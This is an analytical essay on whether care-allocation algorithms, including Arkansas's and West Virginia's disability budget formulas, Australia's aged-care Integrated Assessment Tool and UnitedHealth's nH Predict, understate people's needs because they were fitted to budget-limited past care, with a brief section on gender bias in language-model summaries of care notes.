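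Nobody can check where the hours came from. According to *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by the claimants' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, the state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set them. If officials worked from past packages, old limits may have lowered the hours, because the two earlier programmes capped help at 56 hours a week and, in practice, 48. The new maximum of 81 hours was well above both caps, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it.

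A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of beneficiaries, about 4,000 people, had lost hours, but the state produced no figures for their average loss. The claimants in the main state lawsuit put their own average loss at 43%, according to Justia's summary of the state supreme court's 2017 ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Around 100 people had approached Legal Aid within a year. Most of them had been receiving at least 40 hours a week and lost 20% to 60% of those hours. People whose hours went up had no reason to call a lawyer, and officials maintained that a substantial share of beneficiaries had gained hours.

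Those numbers compare the tool's hours with the nurses' hours, so they can't show on their own whether the tool underestimated need. The state argued that the nurses had been arbitrary and open to favouritism, though IHPI reports that recipients saw no evidence of this. The harm to individuals is better documented. After the cuts, some claimants were not getting enough care by any reasonable standard. Midpage's summary of the *Ledgerwood* case lists people who went without food, stayed in soiled clothing or missed being turned in bed.

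At least part of the shortfall came from software and design errors. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that lawyers discovered during the litigation that the company running the tool had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered hundreds of people's hours. According to AI Now Institute, the framework itself did not identify these conditions, and the software implementing it also had coding errors. In a federal trial, the state's software and the founder of the classification system produced different results for the same client.

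Errors like these can understate need more often than they overstate it, because leaving out a serious illness usually makes a person look less needy. Once a programmer has found a coding error, they can correct it by comparing the program with its specification, without finding out how much care people should have received, as they would need to for a label fault.

Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the system, never promised that its hours would be sufficient. He told the reporter, "You could argue everybody ought to get a lot more care out there", but said that an algorithm lets officials do what they can with the resources they have. On his account, the groups are a way to divide a limited supply of care fairly. They may serve that purpose well, but a person's allotted hours are not an estimate of their need. Fries had also advised officials to phase in cuts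 and leave staff some room to adjust the results, and he called what Arkansas did instead "really stupid".

The state courts decided the case on how the Arkansas Department of Human Services had made its rule. According to the department, a judge barred it in May 2018 from using the groups to allocate hours because its public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. A federal Medicaid official wrote that her agency would not approve a return to the old method, in which nurses set hours at their discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

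Arkansas moved to another system in 2019. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the case, told The Markup that the new eligibility assessment removed about 30% of the people who had previously qualified. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that a later suit over reduced and terminated services in the same programme was settled. None of these outcomes established how many hours people in each group needed.

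### A label that fell with the money: West Virginia

Of these cases, West Virginia's provides the best evidence that a budget changed the label. From 2011 a contractor, APS Healthcare, set budgets for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The formula was secret, but according to a state official it used people's assessments and a statistical comparison with what similar members had used in 2010. Past provision was therefore all or a large part of the label.

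For some years the formula had less effect because the contractor routinely approved care plans that cost more than the formula's figure. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia's *T. et al v. Bowling et al* (2016), usually known as *Michael T. v. Bowling*, officials found in September 2014 that the programme was over budget and told the contractor to stop approving such plans on its own. The number of members who received more than the formula's figure fell from 1,962 in 2014 to 466 in 2015. The state decided on substantial cuts for the plaintiffs, although their needs had not diminished. The judgment gives no average percentage for the cuts.

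The state said it was cutting services to stay within its $89 million budget and to take some people off a waiting list of 1,100, according to The Dominion Post. For the claimants, then, the state approved less because of its budget while their need stayed the same, which is what it takes to show that cost influenced a label.

It's harder to say how far the formula underestimated need across the whole programme. The 1,962 people were about 43% of members, but even a formula that was right on average would give too little to about half the people it covered. To show that the errors ran mostly in one direction, an auditor would also have to know how many members had more than they needed. The state's acting Medicaid commissioner also doubted that the contractor's generous approvals had reflected real need.

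In September 2016 the court ordered the state to restore the claimants' 2014 budgets while the case continued. Nobody outside the contractor, not even the state official in charge of the programme, knew how the formula weighed its factors, so people had no way to challenge the result. The state had also won every appeal hearing that fiscal year. The judge said explicitly that the decision concerned procedure and did not settle whether the budgets were too low.

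The state responded by replacing the formula. A consulting firm, the Lewin Group, ran regressions on members' actual spending in the 2016 plan year to find which of hundreds of factors explained it. The five that remained were living situation, two kinds of problem behaviour, motor skills and personal living skills. The state turned them into a table of base budgets and additions that it planned to publish online.

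The court's later order in *T. et al v. Bowling et al* includes a worked example. A person living with family had a base budget of $38,283 to $44,231. Extremely serious outward behaviour problems added $4,287, and a certain level of motor difficulty added $5,836, for a total between $48,406 and $54,354. The state's brief gave a lower total because it used the amount for milder behaviour problems. The judge noticed the mistake, which no judge could have done with the secret formula.

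Anyone can check the sums in a published table, but the table still predicts what the state spent. The new labels came from 2016, after the state had tightened approvals. When the state had refused services that a person needed, the data showed only lower spending. It is uncertain how much this lowered the new budgets overall, because most of the people who sued had kept their old services while their appeals were pending, and the state said that hundreds of other members now had more funding than in 2014.

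The plan also kept each person's budget within 20% of what they had spent in 2016, unless their circumstances changed. Suppose a woman spent $30,000 that year because the state had refused part of her plan, and the new table gives her $50,000. Her budget would be $36,000. According to the state, the limit on increases would hold down the budgets of 35.2% of members, while the limit on cuts would protect 6.8%. The state also intended to refit the table to later spending every year or two, to make it "even more accurate over time". Refitting would bring the table closer to actual spending, but that spending would by then depend partly on budgets set with the table.

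Past spending also understates need when relatives provide unpaid care, a problem separate from budget limits. About three-quarters of members lived in family homes. One claimant, Tara R., lost her state appeal over a reduced budget and then moved out of her family's home into staffed accommodation. Her calculated budget rose above what she had received before the cuts. A formula fitted to spending in family homes leaves out the care relatives provide, so its budgets will be too low for households where relatives can no longer provide it.

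The court objected mainly to secrecy, and the state's new plan largely addressed that. Better notices, a cleaner sample and corrected code would have helped people in all three states, but a developer could not have learned from these changes what the packages should have cost.

### England's "starting point"

English councils call their budget tools resource allocation systems. These systems convert an assessment into points and the points into an indicative budget, a first estimate that the council gives before it plans the person's care. Examples include Burke and Hancock's points formula and the one Cambridgeshire used for KM, both simple enough to work out by hand.

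Series and Clements (2013), in *Putting the Cart before the Horse*, used freedom of information requests to study these systems. They criticised councils for producing a sum of money before working out what support a person needed and what it would cost. An early figure can shape the care plan, since a social worker who knows that the estimate is £200 a week may hesitate to propose £300 of care.

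Councils reply that the figure is only a starting point. In 2010, when a Mrs Savva challenged the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, the Court of Appeal held that the council could lawfully start from a points-based estimate but had to give her adequate reasons for the final budget. The Supreme Court took a similar view in KM's case two years later.

The defence is sound in principle. If a council costs the person's actual care plan and pays for it, an initial estimate that is too low does little damage. There is also evidence that final budgets can differ from the formula's figure in either direction. Cambridgeshire offered KM well over its formula's figure, while the council that Burke and Hancock studied agreed budgets about a fifth below its formula's total.

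But raising an estimate that is too low costs money, and the same shortage that lowered past packages can prevent it. West Virginia also treated its formula as a starting point until September 2014. Then the programme ran over budget, and within a year the number of people who got more than their estimate had fallen by three-quarters. An English council that relies on individual review to correct its formula should therefore be able to show how often reviewers raise the figure in a bad financial year, and whether they have to ask a funding panel first.

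### Computer-generated disability budgets in Australia

In 2026, Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, was moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a participant's budget after a support needs assessment. Davy compares these plans to the scoring tool that already classifies older Australians for home care, and reports that the weighting in the disability tools is not public.

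An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the designers are fitting the tool to plans that the scheme approved in the past. If they are, any cuts in those plans will carry over into the tool's allocations. To settle this, the scheme would have to publish not only the weights but also the data it used and any scaling it applied to meet a spending target.

### Understated need without a budget

A language model can also understate need when budgets have not affected its labels. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the case notes of 617 older people from an English council and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. Language models then summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Only gender differed between the versions, so any consistent difference within the pairs came from how the model treated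 gender.

Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more often and more directly. In one pair of summaries based on the same notes, it described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent and able to look after herself despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such pattern. Both models are now old, and the study measured the wording of summaries, not the care people later received.

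Gemma was not fitted to care packages, so budget-limited labels are an unlikely explanation for the difference. Like the American comparison of Black and White patients, the study shows a disparity but not necessarily under-provision bias, because it did not independently measure how much care either group needed.

The two faults need separate fixes. If a council's budget formula was fitted to packages that a panel had cut, raising its cost estimates would not correct a summary that leaves out a woman's poor mobility. Over time, however, biased summaries could also distort the formula. If social workers rely on them when they plan care, women may get smaller packages than men with the same needs. A budget tool fitted to those packages would then reproduce the difference, even in a council that had plenty of money.

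## Assessors' judgements as measures of need: Australia's home-care algorithm

A developer who distrusts past care packages as a measure of need can ask experts how much support each applicant requires and fit the formula to their answers. Australia seems to have done something close to this for the Integrated Assessment Tool, which since November 2025 has set the funding level of every older person newly assessed for Support at Home, the national home-care programme. The experts' answers could avoid the budget limits that lowered packages in West Virginia, if the experts judged need without thinking about money.

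Most of the public argument has been about whether assessors may overrule the tool. There is much less evidence on the separate question of whether its funding levels are too low.

### From an interview to a funding level

An assessor interviews the older person and enters answers about walking, washing, memory, mood, safety and the help that relatives give. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) overview* (2023) lists 13 sections of such questions. Officials told a Senate hearing in early 2026 that an interview can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs, and that assessors do about 24% of interviews by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

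One algorithm then uses the answers to assign a funding level, and another assigns a priority category to people joining the programme. The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, which is also the cap on ongoing funding. An error of one level gives a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year too much or too little, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*.

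Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information describe three layers in the funding algorithm:

1. Function: what the person can and cannot do.
2. Met need: how well the person's existing help already covers those difficulties.
3. Compounding factors: anything that makes life harder for this person than for others with the same abilities and the same help.

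For example, three men might all be unable to shower or cook alone. The first lives with a daughter who helps him with both, and the other two live by themselves. All three have the same level of function, but the second layer separates the first man from the others. If one of the men living alone also has dementia, the third layer can separate him from the other.

The second layer makes the result depend on unpaid care, as the Cambridgeshire formula did in KM's case. If a daughter who cares for her father takes a job in another city, his funding will be too low until somebody reassesses him. This could affect many people, because 47% of those assessed in a 2023 trial of the tool had a carer.

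Assessors in the trial had trouble with this part of the form. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial* (2023) counts 32 comments that the on-screen help was too vague, and gives "is the need being met" as one example. It also counts five comments that some questions, including that one, made little sense for patients in hospital. Nurses wash and feed patients there, so an assessor who answers literally would record a need as met even though it will return when the patient goes home. This error lowers the funding level, though other misreadings of the question could raise it.

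A similar problem could arise when someone who already receives a care package applies for more care. If the tool counted that help as meeting the need, the person would appear to need less because of the care they already had. Australia's Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers, so outsiders can check how those layers treat this case.

The Rules do not contain the third layer, a set of regression equations. In an October 2025 email, an official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". The official compared its transparency to that of the care-home classification, which Eagar and colleagues had based on barcode scans of staff time. The official was right that a regression is simple enough for an expert to check, but the expert would first need to see the equations.

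### What the regressions predict

A panel of clinicians can write rules for the first two layers from professional knowledge. The third layer is a regression, which has to be fitted to a label, so past budgets could most easily have influenced the algorithm there.

Open Forum's article, first published in The Conversation, describes the labels most directly. It says the best method would have been to assess many people, record the services they got and check whether people with different needs did well on them. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts scored the level of support that someone with particular answers would need. On this account, the label is an expert estimate of need, which is closer to actual need than spending, an old package or a record of staff time.

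The services that assessors recommended in the 2023 trial are a related label. From 17 April to 28 July, 22 assessment organisations used a prototype of the tool to complete 22,002 assessments. The department wanted to use the data to refine its classification system, and it commissioned the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were fit for that purpose. Taylor Fry examined the recommended services alongside the answers to the assessment questions, and reported that the department was still working out how to map those services to funding.

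That unfinished step matters because a limited budget can lower the label there even if every recommendation is right. Suppose an assessor recommends 10 hours of help a week, and an hour costs A$100. The person needs A$52,000 of help a year. If the department prices the hour at A$80 to fit its budget, the label becomes A$41,600, which is a fifth too low.

The department also planned to use the trial data for budget costings, including the government's mid-year budget update. Officials could therefore have estimated the national cost of a mapping before choosing it. They could then have fitted the levels to the money available, but the released papers are not evidence that they did so.

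HealthConsult's *Options for the assessment, classification and funding model* (2020), an earlier design study written for the department, leaves the same uncertainty. It considered grouping people into bands with "similar needs/expected resource use", but needs and expected resource use differ wherever resources are short. It also discussed service bundles that experts would develop for groups of similar people, which fits the later account of expert scoring. But the study was comparing options, and developing and testing the chosen model were left for a later phase.

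Budget limits can influence expert judgement without anyone intending it. In Ireland, Keogh and colleagues found that professionals chose far smaller packages once they saw a budget. Australian assessors in 2023 worked in a system with four package sizes and long waits, and some may have recommended what they were used to seeing people get. This would need testing, for instance by giving assessors the same written cases with and without the limits of the old programme.

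Missing data from the trial could also distort the third layer. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most 660 people, completed each of the questionnaires on incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for them. The gaps in the tests of memory and thinking are more worrying, because assessors seldom used these tests in the first half of the trial and the department had to remind them to. If the analysts treated a missing test as a normal result, they would have counted some people with dementia as not having it, and the regression would have understated the extra support that dementia requires.

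Participation was voluntary, and the trial missed its targets for First Nations people, people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, and assessments in hospital. The department acknowledged that the results might not represent these groups. Assessors commented 37 times that the types of service they could recommend, which aimed to help people regain abilities, did not suit everyone. They also asked for a category for maintaining a person's condition, and a few wanted more training on how often to recommend a service. These problems make the recommendations less reliable as labels, but they don't show that the recommendations were too low on average.

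The department later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, that more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 had also informed changes to the algorithm. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the figure but not which data the analysts used from those assessments. If they used only the answers about function and health, budget limits need not have influenced the changes. The risk of that influence would be greater if they used the package levels that delegates approved under the old programme.

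In a hypothetical group of people with the same abilities and the same help at home, those without dementia need A$50,000 of care a year and those with dementia need A$80,000. If the largest package is worth A$60,000, the approved packages average A$50,000 and A$60,000, and a regression on them estimates the effect of dementia as A$10,000 instead of A$30,000. People with several compounding factors are the most likely to need more than the largest package, so most of the error from a cap would be in the third layer.

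The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed the release but could not yet tell whether it was detailed enough for independent specialists to recalculate a person's level. Even complete equations would show only how the algorithm turns answers into a level. To judge whether the levels are too low, an outsider would also need to know what the equations were meant to predict, who produced those values and how the department turned services into dollars.

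### How assessors lost the override

Guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept the tool's result or adjust it, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. Officials told the Senate hearing that the government had decided to remove this override about a year earlier, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget.

The department announced the change in a new assessment manual, which it planned to send to staff on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began. Assessors could still depart from the tool's result to recommend a short-term service, such as end-of-life or restorative care, or a place in a care home, but they could not move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The department said this was because the delegate who signs the decision must follow the criteria in the Rules, which do not allow a level that differs from the algorithm's.

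The software still had an override button, with a prompt for a reason. The department told its staff that it would monitor use of the button from 1 November and raise any use outside the guidance with assessment organisations "as part of our contract management activities". It promised to be supportive and educational. But an organisation that depends on a government contract has a strong reason to discourage its assessors from using the button. If assessors stop using it, the department loses its record of where they disagree with the tool. At the Senate hearing, officials could not say how often delegates had challenged a result.

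David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the delegates were for if they could not change the level. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, answered that they check that the assessor has filled in the tool properly and decide whether the answers describe the person accurately. That check can catch a wrong answer about whether someone can climb stairs, but it doesn't help a person whose answers are all correct and whose level is still too low.

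The algorithm also does not use the notes that assessors type into free-text boxes. Officials said that including the notes would not be practical, and that assessors use them to write the support plan afterwards. In 36 comments from the 2023 trial, assessors had asked for more of these boxes to record circumstances that the fixed answers did not cover.

Leaving the notes out of the regression gives too little money to people whose notes describe a costly complication and too much to the others. Any missing feature can cause errors of this kind. An assessor who had read the notes could have corrected both errors. The omission does not by itself make the average allocation too low, provided that the expert labels took into account the circumstances the notes describe.

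Taylor Fry had not approved the removal of human judgement. It assumed in its review that the classification system would at first run alongside funding assessments, and said it was prudent to operate such a system for a period before using it to determine funding. The review's scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also understood that the department would test the model substantially, and that the results would inform how far a human kept the final say.

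The department often cites the 22,000 assessments as the algorithm's foundation. The assessments did test the questions and supply data, but they did not test the algorithm that now sets funding. The Ombudsman noted that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* (Liao) reports that a Senate estimates hearing established that the algorithm had no trial before its launch. *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* (Rintoul) reports that officials also said nobody had consulted on the final version.

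### Requests for review

An older person who disagrees with a decision has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it.

| | Senate hearing, early 2026 | Early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests since 1 November 2025 | About 800 | 989 |
| Finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decision changed | 24 | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | Not given | 92 |
| Withdrawn | Not given | 215 |
| No legal standing | Not given | 102 |
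| Finalised, outcome not given | 157 | 65 |

The June categories add up to 541, not 606, and Liao's breakdown gives no outcome for the other 65. They may be duplicates or requests that ended in a fresh assessment, but that is a guess.

The share of changed decisions depends heavily on the denominator. In June it was 22% of all finalised requests, up from 13% at the hearing. Among the 224 requests that reviewers are known to have either affirmed or changed, it was 59%. If the missing 65 were also all either affirmed or changed, the share would be between 46% and 68%.

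Even the highest of these figures would be weak evidence of the average error, because people seek a review when they think they have received too little. The published totals also do not show how many changes raised a funding level. The hearing's figures covered decisions by assessment organisations in general, so some requests may have concerned eligibility or priority. If reviewers must follow the same Rules as delegates, many of the changes may have corrected answers on the form but left the algorithm's own errors in place.

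In 2024–25, under the previous system, there were 170 requests. The 989 came in about seven months, so the monthly rate rose roughly tenfold. Many applicants clearly thought something had gone wrong. But the new programme, the loss of the override and the news coverage all came within months of each other, and any of them could have prompted people to object. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate of more than 200,000 a year, fewer than 1% of applicants may have asked for a review. That low share does not prove that the others were satisfied, since frail people may not know they can ask for a review or may not have the energy to do so.

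### The case for taking discretion away

The department argues that assessors' judgements were too inconsistent to keep using. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the Senate hearing that people with similar clinical needs had received very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20% to 25% of packages at level four, then the highest level, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said that some people had been given more than they needed, and cited A$4 billion in unspent funds that had built up in the old programme.

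The figures on level four are good evidence of inconsistency, unless applicants in some places were far sicker than in others. They don't show which places were right, because the jurisdictions near 60% may have been generous or the rest may have been strict. A single algorithm removes these differences by giving the same result for the same answers, but if its training labels are too low, it will still give everyone too little.

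The unspent A$4 billion is harder to interpret. Some of it probably reflects packages larger than their recipients needed, but money also goes unspent when a provider has no staff to send, and a cautious person may save part of a package for a bad month. To use the sum as evidence of over-provision, the department would have to show how much of it belonged to people who were already getting all the care they needed.

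If past approvals were too generous, labels based on them would make the new levels too high, the reverse of under-provision bias. The department's argument is therefore relevant to whether the tool overestimates or underestimates need, and critics of the tool have not disproved it.

The critics' evidence is mostly testimony. From November 2025, providers and clients warned that the tool was assigning lower levels to people who had applied for more care because their condition was getting worse, and refusing some who clearly needed help, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The department replied that the algorithm relies on what assessors enter. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, answered that the output can be entirely wrong even when the input is right. Either explanation is possible in any given case, and a second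 assessor could determine which applies by repeating the interview.

Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, described her "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. She objected to how the government uses the tool, and the questions themselves could still be sound. Open Forum's article comes closest to alleging under-provision bias. It says the algorithm's funding "may be systematically lower" than what experts would set, and that needs related to cognition, safety and complex care may be less well met. It gives no figures for the difference.

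Several of the best-known complaints are about waiting, not the funding level. In June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) describes a man who died after the system rated him a low priority, and reports that the government had quietly begun a rapid review of the algorithm. These are failures of the priority algorithm, which ranks people, so a person with motor neurone disease could be assigned the right funding level and still die before any money arrives.

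Waits were also long before the new tool was introduced. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* cites an investigation by the television programme Four Corners, which found that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already judged they needed. The algorithm did not yet make the final decisions, so it cannot explain those deaths, but they show how scarce care was in the year from which the 200,000 assessments came.

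### Inquiries and the changes due in 2027

The government has made several concessions without restoring the override. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported in July that one of them had not satisfied critics. Liao describes an escalation pathway for complex cases where the funding does not seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can change the answers they entered, but the algorithm still determines the funding level.

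This arrangement could distort the data. If an assessor thinks a woman needs level 5 but the tool assigns level 4, the assessor can get her the extra money only by recording her as more disabled. If many assessors did this, the department's records would show people in worse health than they were, and a model refitted to those records would give less support for each recorded difficulty. An openly recorded override would let assessors correct the level without changing the assessment answers.

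The Ombudsman published the results of the investigation on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, the report found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers produce results. The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients. One recommendation called for plain-language explanations, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a way to seek review. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

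The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, so it supports the complaints about fairness and secrecy much more than any claim about the level of funding.

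Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill in the Senate that would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 be reassessed if they believe the result was wrong. According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

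A Senate committee's interim report then called for immediate changes to the law to restore the override. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the report's finding that flawed automated scoring causes severe delays in care and raises costs. Such delays are a serious harm, but they do not establish that the eight funding levels fall short of what people need.

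The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, with a report due in the first half of the year.

As of late 2026, the claim that the tool is biased towards under-provision is plausible but unproven. The labels may have been expert judgements unaffected by budgets, and budget limits may have mattered only when the department priced the levels, if at all. The department has said that aged-care funding is limited and that standardisation helps to share it fairly, but that describes the system's purpose, not the values used to fit the equations. The independent review could settle much of this if it had clinicians reassess a random sample of applicants, without seeing the tool's level or the price of care, and compared their judgements with the tool's. A sample drawn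 only from people who complained would not show the average error.

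## Past length of stay as a measure of need: insurers' coverage predictions

In Australia, experts seem to have estimated how much support people needed. American insurers that pay for rehabilitation after a hospital stay can use a label that is easier to get, the number of days that earlier patients stayed. The best-known tool of this kind is nH Predict, made by naviHealth, which the insurance group UnitedHealth bought in 2020. Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the tool to end care too soon. Much more is known publicly about how naviHealth's staff used the predictions than about whether the predicted stays were too short.

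### How earlier stays become a prediction

Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits, decide whether to pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients get daily nursing or therapy, and when to stop paying. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the software nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million, then estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. Whether the software uses a regression or looks for the closest matches, an estimate based on how long similar patients stayed will reflect whatever made them leave.

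Medicare covers these stays for patients who need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, as a practical matter, only a facility can provide. By this standard, a patient's need is the number of days until they no longer require such care, but patients also leave for other reasons. Traditional Medicare charges patients nothing for the first 20 days, then a daily fee up to day 100, after which it stops paying.

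Suppose that among patients who look alike in the database, half need 14 days and half need 30, so the average need is 22 days.

| How earlier stays ended | Recorded stays | Predicted stay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stayed as long as they needed | 14 or 30 days | 22 days |
| Patients left on day 20 to avoid the daily fee | 14 or 20 days | 17 days |
| Half of those who needed 30 days went back to hospital on day 10 | 10, 14 or 30 days | 17 days |
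| Facilities that earned more from longer stays kept everyone at least 20 days | 20 or 30 days | 25 days |

The daily fee and the return to hospital both lower the prediction to 17 days, but only the fee is a payment rule. A developer who has the lengths of stay but not the reasons for discharge can't tell which one lowered the prediction.

One of the plaintiffs, Carol Clemens, entered a facility on 18 December 2023, and her doctor prescribed therapy until about 18 January. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying from 2 January. She went home the next day, and six days later she was in an emergency room with bleeding in the brain. A database would show a stay of 16 days, although her doctor had planned about 31. But an independent reviewer had agreed with the insurer that she no longer needed the facility, so the doctor's figure is also open to dispute.

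The measure also depends on whether the database records the days a patient stayed or the days an insurer paid for. UnitedHealth paid for the care of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, from 1 to 20 July 2022. He stayed in the facility until he died a year later, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month. The paid days reflect the insurer's own decision, and the full stay may include months of ordinary residential care, which Medicare does not cover.

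None of this establishes that payment limits lowered nH Predict's estimates. Showing that would require finding out why the six million earlier stays ended. A cluster of discharges on day 20 would be strong evidence, especially if it were missing among patients with extra insurance that covers the daily fee. The lawsuit may not reveal this information. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and what its developers wanted it to achieve, but not the tool's data, rules or source code, which the judge considered irrelevant to a contract dispute.

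### Targets tied to the prediction

Reporters at STAT, a health-news site, found that naviHealth had set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. According to their summary in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, employees had to follow the predictions almost exactly or risk losing their jobs. UnitedHealth Group denied the plaintiffs' version of these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Better evidence may emerge, because the March order also covers documents going back to November 2017 on the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who recommend care.

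Such a target would affect later labels as well as current patients. Suppose the tool predicts 17 days for the group that needs 22 on average, and staff keep the average stay within 1% of that prediction. The next records will average between 16.8 and 17.2 days, so the prediction will look accurate. If naviHealth refits the tool to those records, the estimate can rise by at most 1% each time. Reaching 22 days would take 26 refits, even if staff lengthened stays by the full 1% every time.

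Treating the prediction as a maximum would be worse, because it would start the same decline that the home-care ceilings did. The next prediction would be 15.5 days.

### The company's account

A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the company's tool, nH Predict, does not make coverage decisions and that its predictions "are estimates only". UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which about 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors. These physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and, the company says, do not rely on nH Predict.

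On this account, coordinators use the prediction to prepare for discharge, for instance by ordering safety equipment for the patient's home. In May 2023 they stopped using it for prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before a patient is admitted. The company also says it does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, and the plaintiffs gave the court no evidence to the contrary. Some of the denials in the complaint, such as the decision to end Frank Perry's stay in a rehabilitation hospital, may therefore not have involved nH Predict.

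But coordinators also use the prediction to help set the date of the next coverage review. If the tool predicts 17 days for a woman who needs 30, her case may come up for review almost two weeks before she is ready to leave. A careful physician would extend her stay, but every review is another chance of a mistaken denial. A prediction that is too short can therefore cause patients to lose care even if no physician ever looks at it.

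Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, obtained the records of a patient named Walter. Two days before her payment denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the tool's estimate of 16.6 days in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealthcare, and one case can't show what physicians usually did. But the case is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that physicians make these decisions without relying on the tool.

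### More patients refused

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began an inquiry in May 2023 into UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. In an October 2024 report based on more than 280,000 pages of company documents, its majority staff concluded that insurers were deliberately using prior authorisation to raise profits by targeting expensive stays in care facilities after patients left hospital.

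UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*. The company replied that the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored Medicare's demand for greater scrutiny of this care. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* reports that by December 2022, UnitedHealthcare had a working group on using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and win. An insurer could use such a model to drop the denials it would probably lose on appeal, or to find the patients least likely to appeal.

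This steep rise is weak evidence about nH Predict. NaviHealth started working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, so all three figures come from after that date, and 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic. Refusals before admission also keep patients out of the database rather than shortening their recorded stays, which can raise or lower the prediction, as with a council's deleted applications.

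A comparison between insurers is more informative. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited data from the inspector general of the US health department on people who already lived in nursing homes. NaviHealth's denial rate for these residents was nearly 50% higher than other Medicare Advantage insurers' rate. It also refused them skilled nursing care more than three times as often as it refused other members. NaviHealth was stricter with this group than its competitors, but the comparison does not show whose decisions were right or whether the tool played any part.

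### The 90% error rate

The plaintiffs say nH Predict has a known error rate of 90%. Later in the complaint, they allege that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They make this claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but has not yet proved. The company denies it and says the figure appears to describe the whole market.

Even if the figure is correct, it covers only denials that somebody challenged. The plaintiffs say about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that estimate comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. By the plaintiffs' numbers, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, leaving the other 9,980 untested.

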